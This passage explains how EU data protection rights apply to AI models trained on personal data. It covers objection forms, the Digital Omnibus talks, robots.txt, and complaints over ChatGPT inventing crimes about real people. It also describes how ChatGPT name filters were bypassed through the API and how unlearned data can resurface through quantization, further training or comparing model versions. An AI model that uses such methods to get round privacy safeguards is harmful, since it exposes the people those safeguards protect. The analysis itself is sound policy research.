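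The argument's weak point is its assumption that filtering removes the personal data that matters. A lot of personal data got past the curators of both the Pile and CommonPool. Moerel herself explains that developers cannot remove all of it, because a model needs sentences about people to learn, for example, that the oil is the car's when James inspects a car and finds that it is time for an oil change. Developers can delete card numbers and e-mail addresses with little harm to the model, but deleting every name would do much more harm.

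A developer that filtered in this way would remove Ida's e-mail address but quite possibly keep her name, her town and any mention of the sting that put her in hospital, unless it also managed to exclude posts about health. Her rights would still apply to what remained, including the part she would most want to know about, but they would be harder to use without the e-mail address, the detail that makes her easiest to find.

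Moerel is more convincing when she says that changing the corpus does not change an already trained model. Someone worried about what a chatbot writes about them can ask it without making a formal request. But access also covers where the data came from and who received it. If a developer tells Ida that her post came from Common Crawl and that it passed the data to three other companies, she can write to all four, including three she would not otherwise have known about. The CNIL gives this as the reason for naming sources and recipients precisely, since a dataset can pass through many organisations.

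### When a developer may refuse

At present, Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a controller refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, particularly because the person keeps repeating it. The controller has to prove this.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to widen the exception. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, controllers could charge for or reject access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", but would still bear the burden of proof. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that this would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing and discrimination. People who send access requests to AI developers may well have more than one purpose. For example, a journalist might want to learn which websites the developer scraped, and an author might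 be preparing a copyright claim.

*Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June 2026 from the presidency of the Council of the EU, describes new criteria to help controllers judge whether a request is excessive. Some governments negotiating in the Council wanted to go further and let a controller refuse if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive or abusive. The presidency opposed this, saying it would affect people's rights, depart from recent judgments of the Court of Justice and lead controllers to apply the rule differently.

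The position that the Council agreed on 21 October would make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, though Cornelißen notes that the press release leaves open how much easier. For AI training, the effect depends largely on what counts as excessive. If the controller's effort counts, a developer could refuse Jan de Vries because his name is common. If the requester's motives count, the change would mostly affect people who use access requests to investigate developers, including campaign groups that organise many requests at once. Ida, who wants to know whether a company has her old post, would be less affected. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February. Parliament must then negotiate a final text with the Council before the rules can change.

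## Objection: opting out of training

If Ida Brandsma thinks a developer has her 2017 forum post, she can object by telling the developer to stop using it for training. She does not have to find the post in the developer's data first.

### Who may object, and when a developer may refuse

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object at any time to processing based on legitimate interest or a task in the public interest. It doesn't apply when the legal basis is a contract or consent, though people can withdraw their consent. Since scraping is based on legitimate interest, people whose pages developers collect can object.

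An objection needs "grounds relating to his or her particular situation". Ida could say that the post reveals her stay in hospital and that she wrote it only to find a new home for her hives. Jan de Vries, who simply dislikes a chatbot learning from his remarks about mites, has a weaker case, because millions of people could say the same.

The developer must then stop using the data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override Ida's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. This is a harder test than the one before training. The developer then weighed its interest against those of everyone in the dataset at once, but now it must justify using the data of one person who has explained why she objects. While it decides, Ida can require it to store her post without using it, and if her objection succeeds she can have the post erased.

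The GDPR doesn't define compelling grounds. A developer would struggle to argue that its model depends on one message about beehives. It could argue that retraining a finished model would cost too much, so she has reason to object before training starts. The developer can also refuse her objection if it shows that it cannot identify her, just as it can refuse an access request.

Under Article 21, people can object to direct marketing without giving reasons, and the company can't refuse. One dispute in the EU's current reform of the GDPR has been whether objections to AI training should work the same way.

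The article also requires a controller to tell people about their right to object, separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them. A developer that scraped Ida's post may never communicate with her.

### Meta's objection form

Meta's launch in Europe shows how objection works when a company has a direct relationship with most of the people concerned. In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the regulator raised concerns and Meta paused the plan in June. In September the regulator asked the EDPB for a formal opinion, which became Opinion 28/2024. Meta then revised its proposal and set 27 May 2025 as the start of training.

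The regulator says Meta improved the process by notifying users again, giving them longer notice, making the objection form easier to use, and ensuring that it worked inside the apps and in every European country. Meta kept the form open for more than a year. The regulator also required a report, due in October 2025, on how well the safeguards were working.

Meta's form is more generous than Article 21 in one respect. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection authority, explains that the text field for reasons is optional. The objection takes effect once Meta confirms it in the app or by e-mail, and a confirmed objection from 2024 still counts. People with several accounts must object for each one, unless they have linked the accounts.

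Meta probably saved itself trouble by not insisting on reasons. Otherwise it would have had to assess the particular situation of everyone who objected.

Users who don't want to object can make their old posts private instead, since Meta said it would train only on public ones. They then lose the public audience for those posts.

Neither option covers conversations with Meta's own chatbot. The HmbBfDI reports that Meta trains on these too and offers no way to object. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) complained to Meta that WhatsApp users had received a message saying the company would not train on their chats with the chatbot, while the terms linked at the bottom of the page allowed it to. If Meta also relies on legitimate interest for this training, the right to object under Article 21 applies even if Meta provides no form.

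### Appearing in other people's posts

If the beekeeping club's public Facebook page has a photograph of Ida and Jan, Meta can train on it even if Ida has an account and has objected, because her objection covers only what she published herself. The photograph is excluded only if the person who runs the club's page has objected. The HmbBfDI suggests asking the account holder to object or to delete the picture. If Ida appears on twenty accounts, she has to find all the pictures and ask each account holder.

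Jan has no account, but he can use a separate form that Meta offers for data it took from the public web or licensed from other companies. This form requires more detailed information and supporting documents. Meta can recognise Ida by her login, but Jan has to tell it who he is and where to look for his data. So people who never signed up to Meta's services have to do more to stay out of its models than people who did.

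On 22 May 2025 the Norwegian Consumer Council objected that people without accounts, including children in other people's pictures, seemed to have no way to opt out. The objection was too broad, because they could use the separate form. But that form is for data from outside Meta's networks, so the Council may well be right about Jan's face on the club's page.

### Objecting after training has started

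The Norwegian Consumer Council also accused Meta of turning 27 May into a deadline, although Article 21 allows objections at any time. Meta set no formal deadline, and users can still object. But the HmbBfDI says that a later objection does not affect training between 27 May and the date of the objection, because data is difficult to remove from a trained model. It only keeps the person's posts out of future training.

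A late objection is still useful because companies train new models regularly. Ida's posts might be in the model Meta trained in June 2025 but not in later ones.

Article 21 requires a controller to stop processing an objector's data, but Meta continues to run the old model. If that model contains Ida's data, running it may count as continued processing, and her objection should in principle apply to it. The Hamburg authority's view is that language models contain no personal data, so she would have nothing to object to. The EDPB takes a case-by-case view, under which the model might contain her data. Ida would first have to show that it had memorised something about her, and she has no good way to do that.

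### What an opt-out counts as agreement

Meta confirms each objection, so it presumably knows how many it has received. Neither the Irish regulator's statement nor the Hamburg guide gives a number, so outsiders can't tell whether 1% or 30% of users objected.

The number would in any case be a poor measure of what people want. In the survey of German Meta users that noyb (2025) commissioned, only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, but 27% had never heard of the plans and so could not have objected. Even if everyone who had heard of the plans and did not want them had opted out, between 27% and 34% of users would have counted as accepting, depending on how many of the supporters had heard of the plans. Many people who dislike something never fill in a form about it, so the recorded share would be much higher.

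Opt-in has the opposite fault of treating silence as refusal, when some people who ignore a consent request wouldn't mind the use. The survey's wording may also understate tolerance, because people who don't want a use don't necessarily object to it. So 7% is not a reliable estimate of how many people would have agreed if Meta had asked.

noyb thinks Meta should have asked anyway. Its chairman, Max Schrems, says the company probably knew the answer would be no and decided that its profits came first. This criticism has more force against Meta than against a scraper, because Meta was already sending its users notices about the training and could have put a yes-or-no question in them.

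Meta said publicly that its models need varied data to understand the "nuances and complexities that make up European communities", a passage the Norwegian Consumer Council quotes in its letter. This doesn't directly answer the question about consent, but it suggests an argument that people who agree are not a random sample. On noyb's figures, about five men would take part for every two women, and a model trained on their posts would learn less about how everyone else writes. But 7% of Meta's estimated 274 million EU users is about 19 million people, and their public posts would still be a lot of text. It is therefore unclear whether Meta needed everyone else's posts, and the Norwegian council complained that Meta had not published a full balancing test that would let outsiders check.

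The GDPR does not rank its legal bases, so Meta had no general duty to prefer consent, but the council saw two possible exceptions. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising, partly because users could not reasonably expect it. The council thought the same reasoning should apply to using old posts for AI training. It also suspected that Meta was breaching the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining personal data across their services. Consumer groups took some of these arguments to court.

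### Signals that websites send

Meta's form does not help Ida object to the many other developers that might have her forum post. In theory, Article 21(5) of the GDPR could, because it lets people who use an online service object by automated means, such as a browser setting. But a browser sends its signals only to the sites Ida visits, and she has never visited the website of the developer that downloaded her post from an archive.

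The signals that crawlers do encounter come from websites. The oldest is robots.txt, which dates from 1994 and lists rules for crawlers by name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, and the formal standard of 2022 states that the rules are not a form of access control. An operator who wants to keep out AI crawlers but stay in search engines has to know the crawlers' names and add new ones as companies launch them.

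The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025 to improve on this. Its drafts define a common vocabulary, so that an operator could allow search and refuse AI training without naming any company. The operator would put the preference in robots.txt or have the server send it with each page. The standard would not enforce the preference.

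EU copyright law gives such signals legal weight. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the copyright holder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be in an appropriate form, such as a machine-readable one. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for detecting and respecting these reservations.

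None of this gives Ida a say, because the forum's operator writes the robots.txt file. If he blocks AI crawlers, those that comply won't collect her post, even if she wouldn't have minded. If he welcomes them, or never thinks about it, they collect her post along with everyone else's. She probably owns the copyright in her message, if it is original enough to have any, but she can't edit the machine-readable file, and lawyers disagree about whether a sentence in the post itself would count as a reservation of rights. When another member writes that Ida nearly died of a bee sting, any copyright in that sentence belongs to that member.

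The forum operator's choice can still affect how much Ida's interests count legally, because in the EDPB's view it helps determine whether she could expect scraping. A recital (explanatory paragraph) in the Council of the EU's draft *Digital Omnibus* (21 May 2026) also lists respect for such technical signals as a factor in weighing a developer's interest against people's rights.

How much blocking achieves depends on whether crawlers comply. For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) varied robots.txt instructions over 40 days and tracked 130 self-identified bots in a university's web logs. The bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reported that the share of AI bot visits ignoring robots.txt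 rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to 12.9% by the end of the next quarter.

TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails, and one university's sites may not be typical. AI search crawlers mostly fetch pages to answer users' questions, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about crawlers that collect training data. Neither measurement covers 2026, and both may understate the problem because scrapers that disguise themselves as ordinary browsers are harder to count.

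### The EU's proposed rule for AI training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. EU governments and Parliament dealt with the AI Act changes separately, and those have applied since July 2026. They are still negotiating the GDPR changes, which would add that law's first article specifically about AI.

Under the Commission's Article 88c, developers could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI where appropriate, unless another EU or national law explicitly required consent. The article listed possible safeguards, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a discussion note of 20 February, describes as including more transparency and an "unconditional right to object".

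That would have treated objections to AI training much like objections to direct marketing. Ida would not have had to mention the hospital, and the developer could not have claimed compelling grounds. She would still have had to know about the training, help the developer find her post and object in time. The list of safeguards was also non-exhaustive, and it was somewhat unclear whether each item was compulsory.

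PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that the EU's data protection authorities said in a joint opinion that the unconditional right went further than the existing Article 21(1), and recommended putting it into Article 21 itself. noyb's *Digital Omnibus* adds that the authorities did not strictly oppose the proposed article but thought it clarified little, because companies would still have to apply the three-step test for legitimate interest.

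In April 2026 the governments' negotiators in the Council dropped Article 88c. The presidency, which chairs the negotiations, explained why in another *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* note (2026), dated 17 April. It said the article added nothing because regulators had already confirmed that AI developers could use legitimate interest. Some governments also thought the GDPR should not single out a technology or appear to favour one legal basis, and worried that an unconditional right to object would be technically difficult to implement.

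The last point is only partly convincing. Meta already lets its users object without giving reasons. The technical difficulty is in finding scraped data and removing it from a trained model, and a developer faces both problems whenever an ordinary objection succeeds. An unconditional right to object would mainly increase the number of successful objections.

Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* overstated the change, since developers could still rely on legitimate interest without the article. In the May draft, the Council of the EU had moved the point into a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but is not itself a rule. The recital mentioned collecting less data and preventing models from disclosing it, but not an unconditional right to object. Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise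 text* (2026) that it was hard to see any real simplification left for AI. By early September, the Irish presidency had put the provision back, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*.

The governments agreed their position on 21 October, with the article now numbered 88bis. According to Cornelißen, developers may process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, the balancing test remains, and safeguards and the Article 21 right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The position omits the Commission's unconditional right to object.

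If the words "whatever its legal basis" extend Article 21 to data that a company uses under a contract, people could object to uses they can't object to now. But noyb's *AI* (2026) says the references to Article 21 and to the general duty to take protective measures add nothing, because both apply anyway. Which reading is right depends on whether a court would take the new article to widen Article 21 or only to restate it. Either way, Ida would have to give reasons and the developer could refuse.

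Supporters and critics also disagree about what the article would do to the balancing test. Thirteen business and consumer groups, mostly from Central and Eastern Europe, set out the supporters' case in *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), a letter to the Council published by the Hungarian association IVSZ. They objected to a draft that mentioned legitimate interest only in a recital, arguing that it left small firms facing costly and uncertain assessments and that regulators in different countries could reach different answers. They also wanted to remove the exception for laws that require consent, fearing that the exception would make the article useless in practice. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) defended the original AI provisions as settling questions that the EDPB had deliberately left open.

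noyb says that under the Council's text the law would simply assume that an AI company's interest outweighs people's rights, even for people who were never its customers and for data that is decades old. Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". EDRi had already warned that Article 88c could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is lawful and make the right to object ineffective. A company that can point to an article endorsing its purpose would presumably find it easier to argue that its grounds for refusing Ida are compelling.

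noyb's description is too strong if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test survives, because a company would still have to carry it out. But then it is hard to see why businesses want the article so much. The likeliest effect is somewhere in between. Regulators and courts would still weigh the interests in each case, but with a hint from the legislature about which way to lean.

For health data like that in Ida's post, the position sets out duties for developers much like those in the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, including a duty to delete any they find. These duties would apply even if Ida did not object. The business groups regard the duty to search for sensitive data and delete it as paperwork with little benefit for the people concerned, and would prefer to drop it.

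Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany's reasons included trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, and it was hardly defending the right to object. noyb's *KI* (2026), which published leaked German proposals in September, says the government wanted to go further than the presidency by also restricting people's rights to information and correction against AI companies.

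Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a campaign site that scores members on their privacy record. On 19 November a coalition of campaign groups urged EU lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, as LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) records. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and that position could still include the unconditional right to object that the Commission originally proposed.

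## Rectification and erasure: changing what a trained model says about a person

If Ida Brandsma's objection succeeds, the developer keeps her post out of its next model. On paper, Articles 16 and 17 of the GDPR go further, because the rights to correction and deletion also apply to an existing model if it contains personal data. Authorities disagree about whether models do. People have tried to use these rights against ChatGPT, usually because it produced something false about them.

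### Two complaints against OpenAI

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as noyb's chairman, Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for him, and he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking everything else about him too.

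A wrong birthday does little harm, but it is a good test of rectification because there is one undisputed correct answer, which a clerk could enter in a database in a minute.

The second complaint was about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the answer, which noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces, he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. ChatGPT correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, the number of his sons and, roughly, the age gap between them. When Holmen wrote to OpenAI, he received a template reply. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data and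 suggested a fine.

By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web, which noyb conceded might make the story less likely to appear again. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said the answer came from an earlier version and that it had since updated its models.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission now has both cases. The Austrian authority tried to settle the birthday complaint, then decided it could not handle the case alone. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and that it was still pending that December. In the Holmen case, noyb argued that Norway was competent to handle the complaint because OpenAI's American company runs the model, but the file went to Ireland. noyb's log of that case has no entry after June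 2025 and still listed it as pending on 24 November 2026, 20 months after the complaint.

The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes the outcome of one complaint made through the Dutch authority. In June 2023 the complainant asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data in its training sets. OpenAI eventually explained that it had no index linking the training data to particular people. It could search for a verified identifier such as an e-mail address, but that would not find every mention of the person. It searched for the address and found nothing. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The regulator asked whether the person was satisfied, received no reply, and in May 2025 recorded the complaint as resolved. The record mentions no change to the models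 that OpenAI was already running.

### Why correcting the source does not correct the model

Suppose a local newspaper wrote in 2018 that Ida ran a honey company, and she persuades it to correct the article. The old version survives in archives and datasets, as her deleted forum post did, and the correction does not change a model already trained on the old version. Even if the developer corrects its own dataset, the change affects only models it trains afterwards.

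Often there is no page to correct. For example, nobody had published an article saying that Holmen killed his children. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that such answers are new content, which the model generates by continuing text with likely words, rather than copies of incorrect training data. News reports often answer the question "Who is" followed by a Norwegian name, and the people in those reports have often done something terrible.

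This creates a conflict between the rights to rectification and erasure. To give Schrems's birthday correctly, a model has to contain it or look it up. If a developer deletes accurate documents about a person, the model has less information to draw on and may produce more false claims about them. People who want a chatbot to describe them accurately therefore need a different remedy from people who don't want it to describe them at all. The second group mostly needs the chatbot to respond that it doesn't have the information.

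The article also argues that whether an invented statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The statements about Holmen would probably qualify, since the answer read like a news summary and gave a place, a date and a prison sentence. He would have a harder case if a user had asked for a crime story with a villain of that name.

*Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the rights to rectification and erasure, concludes that a developer has to examine the model itself and not just its training data.

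Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so a tester who asks the same question 100 times without seeing the false story has not ruled it out. A story that appears in 3% of answers would be absent from all 100 about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). To get the same assurance for a story that appears in 0.3% of answers, the tester has to ask about 1,000 times, and then repeat the test with different wording.

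### Retraining from scratch

The most thorough remedy is to remove the documents from the dataset and retrain the model from scratch. The new model has never processed them, so its parameters cannot contain them. This guarantee covers only the documents that the search found. In the example of Jan de Vries, the best search missed 28 of the 60 documents about him, so the new model would still be trained on those 28.

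A leading model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and no developer will spend that to remove one forum post. It is disputed whether the law could require retraining. Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023), cited by Grasshoff and colleagues, argue that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining because no other method had a proven guarantee. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) instead weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm to the person against the cost to the developer. For example, if a politician asks to be removed from a model that accurately describes public figures, the developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs too much. But if an insurance model trained on real cases reveals a customer's settlement, the developer must in principle offer that customer a solution.

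The CNIL mentions false accusations of crime as a harm that counts in this balance, so Holmen would have a strong claim to some remedy, though perhaps not to retraining. The CNIL also warns developers that if the techniques improve, they may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

A developer that collects requests and handles them together pays for one retraining per batch, however many requests the batch contains. If training costs €50 million, retraining for a single request would cost €50 million, but retraining for 100,000 requests collected before the next run would cost €500 per request.

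Batching requests causes delays. If a developer starts a training run every three months and each run takes two months, someone who makes a request just after a run starts will wait five months, two more than the GDPR allows. The CNIL accepts periodic retraining but suggests that developers use output filters in the meantime.

If a developer is going to train a new model anyway, leaving Ida's post out takes little more work than finding it. But this helps her only if the developer also withdraws the old model. Some developers cannot retrain the same model because they have deleted the training data, which the CNIL does not require them to keep just for this purpose.

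### Splitting the data into shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, a way to retrain only part of a system. The developer divides the training data at random into, say, 100 shards and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, the system combines the outputs of all 100 models, for example by a vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the parameters before each new slice.

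When Ida asks for deletion, the developer finds the shard that contains her post and retrains that shard's model without it, starting from the copy saved before the slice that contained the post. The other 99 models were not trained on the post, so they don't need to change. This gives the same guarantee as full retraining, because no remaining parameter depends on her post. For a single request, it takes less than 1% of the work.

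The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. With S shards, one random request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and K independent requests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. On average, the developer therefore has to retrain a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K of the shards.

| Requests in the batch (K) | Share to retrain with 100 shards | Share to retrain with 1,000 shards |
|---|---|---|
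| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |

With 100 shards, 100 requests affect about 63 of them, and 1,000 requests affect practically all. When requests are batched, sharding is useful only if the batch contains fewer requests than there are shards. Handling 1,000 requests one by one would take 1,000 full trainings on an undivided dataset, but the equivalent of ten with 100 shards. Handling all 1,000 in a single batch would take at most one, with or without shards.

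The formula also assumes that each request concerns a single document. Jan has 60, and if the developer scattered them at random, his request alone would affect about 45 of the 100 shards. The developer could put everything about one person into the same shard only if it knew which documents were about that person before the request. Sorting by website would keep Jan's forum posts together but leave the newspaper articles in other shards.

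Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA made deletion 4.63 times as fast as retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of images, it was only 1.36 times as fast. These tests used classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A large language model gets much of its ability from the amount of text it is trained on, so a model trained on one hundredth of that text would be far weaker. The developer would also have to run 100 models to answer each question. A commercial chatbot is unlikely to work this way, although sharding might suit a small model with a narrow task, such as the CNIL's insurance example.

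### Approximate unlearning

Most research on machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining the model from scratch. The developer instead trains the existing model a little further, using a "forget set" of text to remove and a "retain set" of text on which the model should perform as before. On the forget set, the developer either reverses ordinary training, making the correct next token less likely, or trains the model to give a neutral reply. On the retain set, training continues as usual. Because both sets are small compared with the original corpus, this takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for retraining.

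This method does not guarantee that the data's influence is removed. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish it from exact unlearning, such as SISA, because it suppresses that influence and may leave traces. Several tests published in 2025 show how much can remain.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that quantization can restore material a model was supposed to have forgotten. People who run models on their own computers often quantize them, which means rounding the parameters to fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. When the unlearning method also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, the model retained on average 21% of the material before quantization and 83% after its parameters were rounded to four bits. The likely reason is that a method that protects other abilities changes the parameters only slightly, so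 rounding often turns the old and new values into the same number. Someone who downloads an "unlearned" model and compresses it to run on a laptop could bring back the deleted text without meaning to.

Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, took models that had been trained to forget certain text and recovered it by training them further on small amounts of loosely related public material. After training on general encyclopedia information about the Harry Potter series, a model could again reproduce passages of the books word for word.

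In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger method. They first unlearned the material, then trained a partly reset copy of the model to imitate the result. In small artificial tasks, the copy resisted attempts to recover the material as well as a model that had never seen it, but the method took 60% to 80% of the computing power of retraining from scratch.

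These experiments used books, news articles or dangerous technical knowledge, and the models had learned a lot of this material. Ida's post appeared once, so there may be nothing to recover. Quantization and further training also require a copy of the parameters, which outsiders don't have for a closed commercial model. The results matter most for models that anyone can download, and for people who appear in hundreds of documents, as many minor public figures do.

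Unlearning can also damage the rest of the model. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, unlearned models typically perform worse than retrained ones, and performance may fall exponentially as developers remove more data. The losses can be larger for some groups of people than for others. One deletion would probably do no visible harm, but a developer that receives requests every day would eventually have to retrain the model. Grasshoff and colleagues say it is unclear how far a developer could cite such damage as a reason to refuse a deletion request.

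Deleting a person's data from a model can expose that data. An attacker who can query the model before and after the deletion can compare the answers to look for what was removed. Researchers have used this method to reconstruct deleted records almost exactly, though from simple models, not large language models. If anyone can download a model, its earlier version usually remains available for comparison.

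Ida also cannot easily check the result. There is no standard way to verify unlearning, so she would have to trust the developer's claim that it worked.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping reflect this situation. They say that if a model reveals sensitive data despite the developer's precautions, the developer should immediately strengthen its output filters or restrict certain prompts. In the longer term, the EDPB wants developers to consider unlearning, which it says may replace filters or retraining if the algorithms can one day guarantee deletion. The passage covers only special categories of data that a developer collects by accident. It would cover the sting that put Ida in hospital but not Schrems's birthday, although the technical difficulty is the same.

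### Output filters

An output filter checks the model's answers before the user sees them, and blocks or changes any that contain something on a list. It is cheap, takes effect within hours and does not change the model.

In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. A news report in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter that reacted to certain names in any context. TechSpot lists five others: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood is an Australian mayor who exposed a bribery scandal. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for it, and OpenAI added the filter after he threatened to sue. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment case involving Turley, a law professor, and cited a *Washington Post* article about it.

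Obvious tricks did not get past the filter. For example, TechSpot reports that typing a name backwards and asking the chatbot to reverse it did not work. But the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported that the filter applied only to the ChatGPT apps, not to the interface through which other companies connect to OpenAI's models. A company that built its own chatbot on the same model could still have shown its customers whatever the model produced about Hood.

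To block a name, the software has to compare each answer with it, so the company must keep the name. Someone who asks OpenAI to forget her is therefore added to a list of people who made the same request. The company could store a coded version of each name instead, but anyone who obtained the list could encode common names and look for matches. Similarly, under the Dutch complainant's settlement, OpenAI can filter an e-mail address out of future training data only if it keeps the address.

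The list can also become public without a leak. If a chatbot will discuss everyone except one person, users can tell that something is being hidden, and journalists quickly connected several of the blocked names with earlier disputes. The CNIL is similarly concerned that a blacklist changes the pattern of a system's answers enough for an attacker to work out who has objected.

A filter on a name also affects everyone who shares it. If ChatGPT blocked "Jan de Vries" at the request of the retired bus driver, it could no longer mention the economic historian of that name, the Dutch racer who won motorcycling world titles in the 1970s, or thousands of private people. Blocking the name only when it appears with "Groningen" would spare most of them but let through any false story that didn't mention the town. The filter would also miss "J. de Vries" and "imkerjan" unless the driver supplied those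 too. A more precise filter could block only the false claim, for instance by stopping any answer that links Hood with prison. The company would then have to keep a list of defamatory statements beside the names of the people they concern, and a leak of that list would be worse than a leak of the names alone.

For these reasons the CNIL prefers general rules to blacklists. Software can detect names and other personal details in an answer and replace them, unless the system's purpose is to produce personal data. This treats namesakes alike and requires no list of people who complained. It also protects people who never thought to ask, so it might have stopped the story about Holmen before he saw it, whereas a filter on his name could only have been added afterward.

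But a general chatbot has to answer questions about people such as politicians and authors, so the rule must distinguish public from private persons. Brian Hood is a mayor, so he might well count as public and have no protection. Ida might become a public person by chairing the national beekeepers' association.

Grasshoff and colleagues regard filters as emergency measures at best, because researchers have documented ways around them and the data stays in the model. The CNIL is more willing to accept filters when retraining would be disproportionate, provided the developer shows that they work and that users can't circumvent them. The last condition is demanding if it means that no user can ever get around the filter.

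### Looking up the facts

A chatbot can also use retrieval, which means searching the web or a database, adding the results to the user's question and basing its answer on them. This comes closest to rectification in the ordinary sense. If Schrems's official biography gives his birthday, the chatbot can read it there. If the page is wrong, he can have it corrected, and the chatbot's next answer may change without retraining the model.

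Retrieval requires a search for each question, which many chatbots already carry out, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The model may rely on the wrong page, mix up two people, or fall back on its parameters when the search finds nothing. That last case is the usual one for private individuals such as Holmen, about whom there was little online before his complaint. Someone who runs the same model without a search tool still gets the old answers.

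Retrieval also makes some people easier to find. Even if a model hasn't memorised Ida's post, it could use a search tool to find a surviving copy on another site and summarise it for anyone who asks. The EDPB warns that models connected to web search might identify people who meant to write anonymously.

The company she has to write to may depend on which component produced the answer. The CNIL notes that people may think a model contains their data when the answer came from a search or a connected database. If a third party added the database, that party has to handle the request. Deletion there is straightforward because the database has an entry to remove.

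### Copies down the supply chain

Everything so far assumes a single model held by one company. In practice, companies adapt a model, combine it with others and pass the results on. Grasshoff and colleagues call the resulting versions "models in the dark" because their users, and often the companies behind them, don't know which models they came from. Companies usually know only their immediate suppliers and customers.

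What a developer owes Ida after it has corrected its own model depends on how it distributes that model:

- If it runs the model on its own servers and sells access, it has to update only its own copy.
- If it gave the model to particular companies, Article 19 applies as it does to shared datasets, so it has to tell them about the change where it reasonably can. The CNIL wants it to send them an updated version and, if necessary, oblige them by contract to use it.
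- If it published the model for anyone to download, Article 17(2) requires reasonable steps to inform other controllers that she has asked for erasure. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that this duty has no counterpart for rectification.

In the last case, a developer would hardly know whom to tell. Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could come with an update mechanism, as other software does, but the files are many gigabytes and nobody can force a downloader to install the new version.

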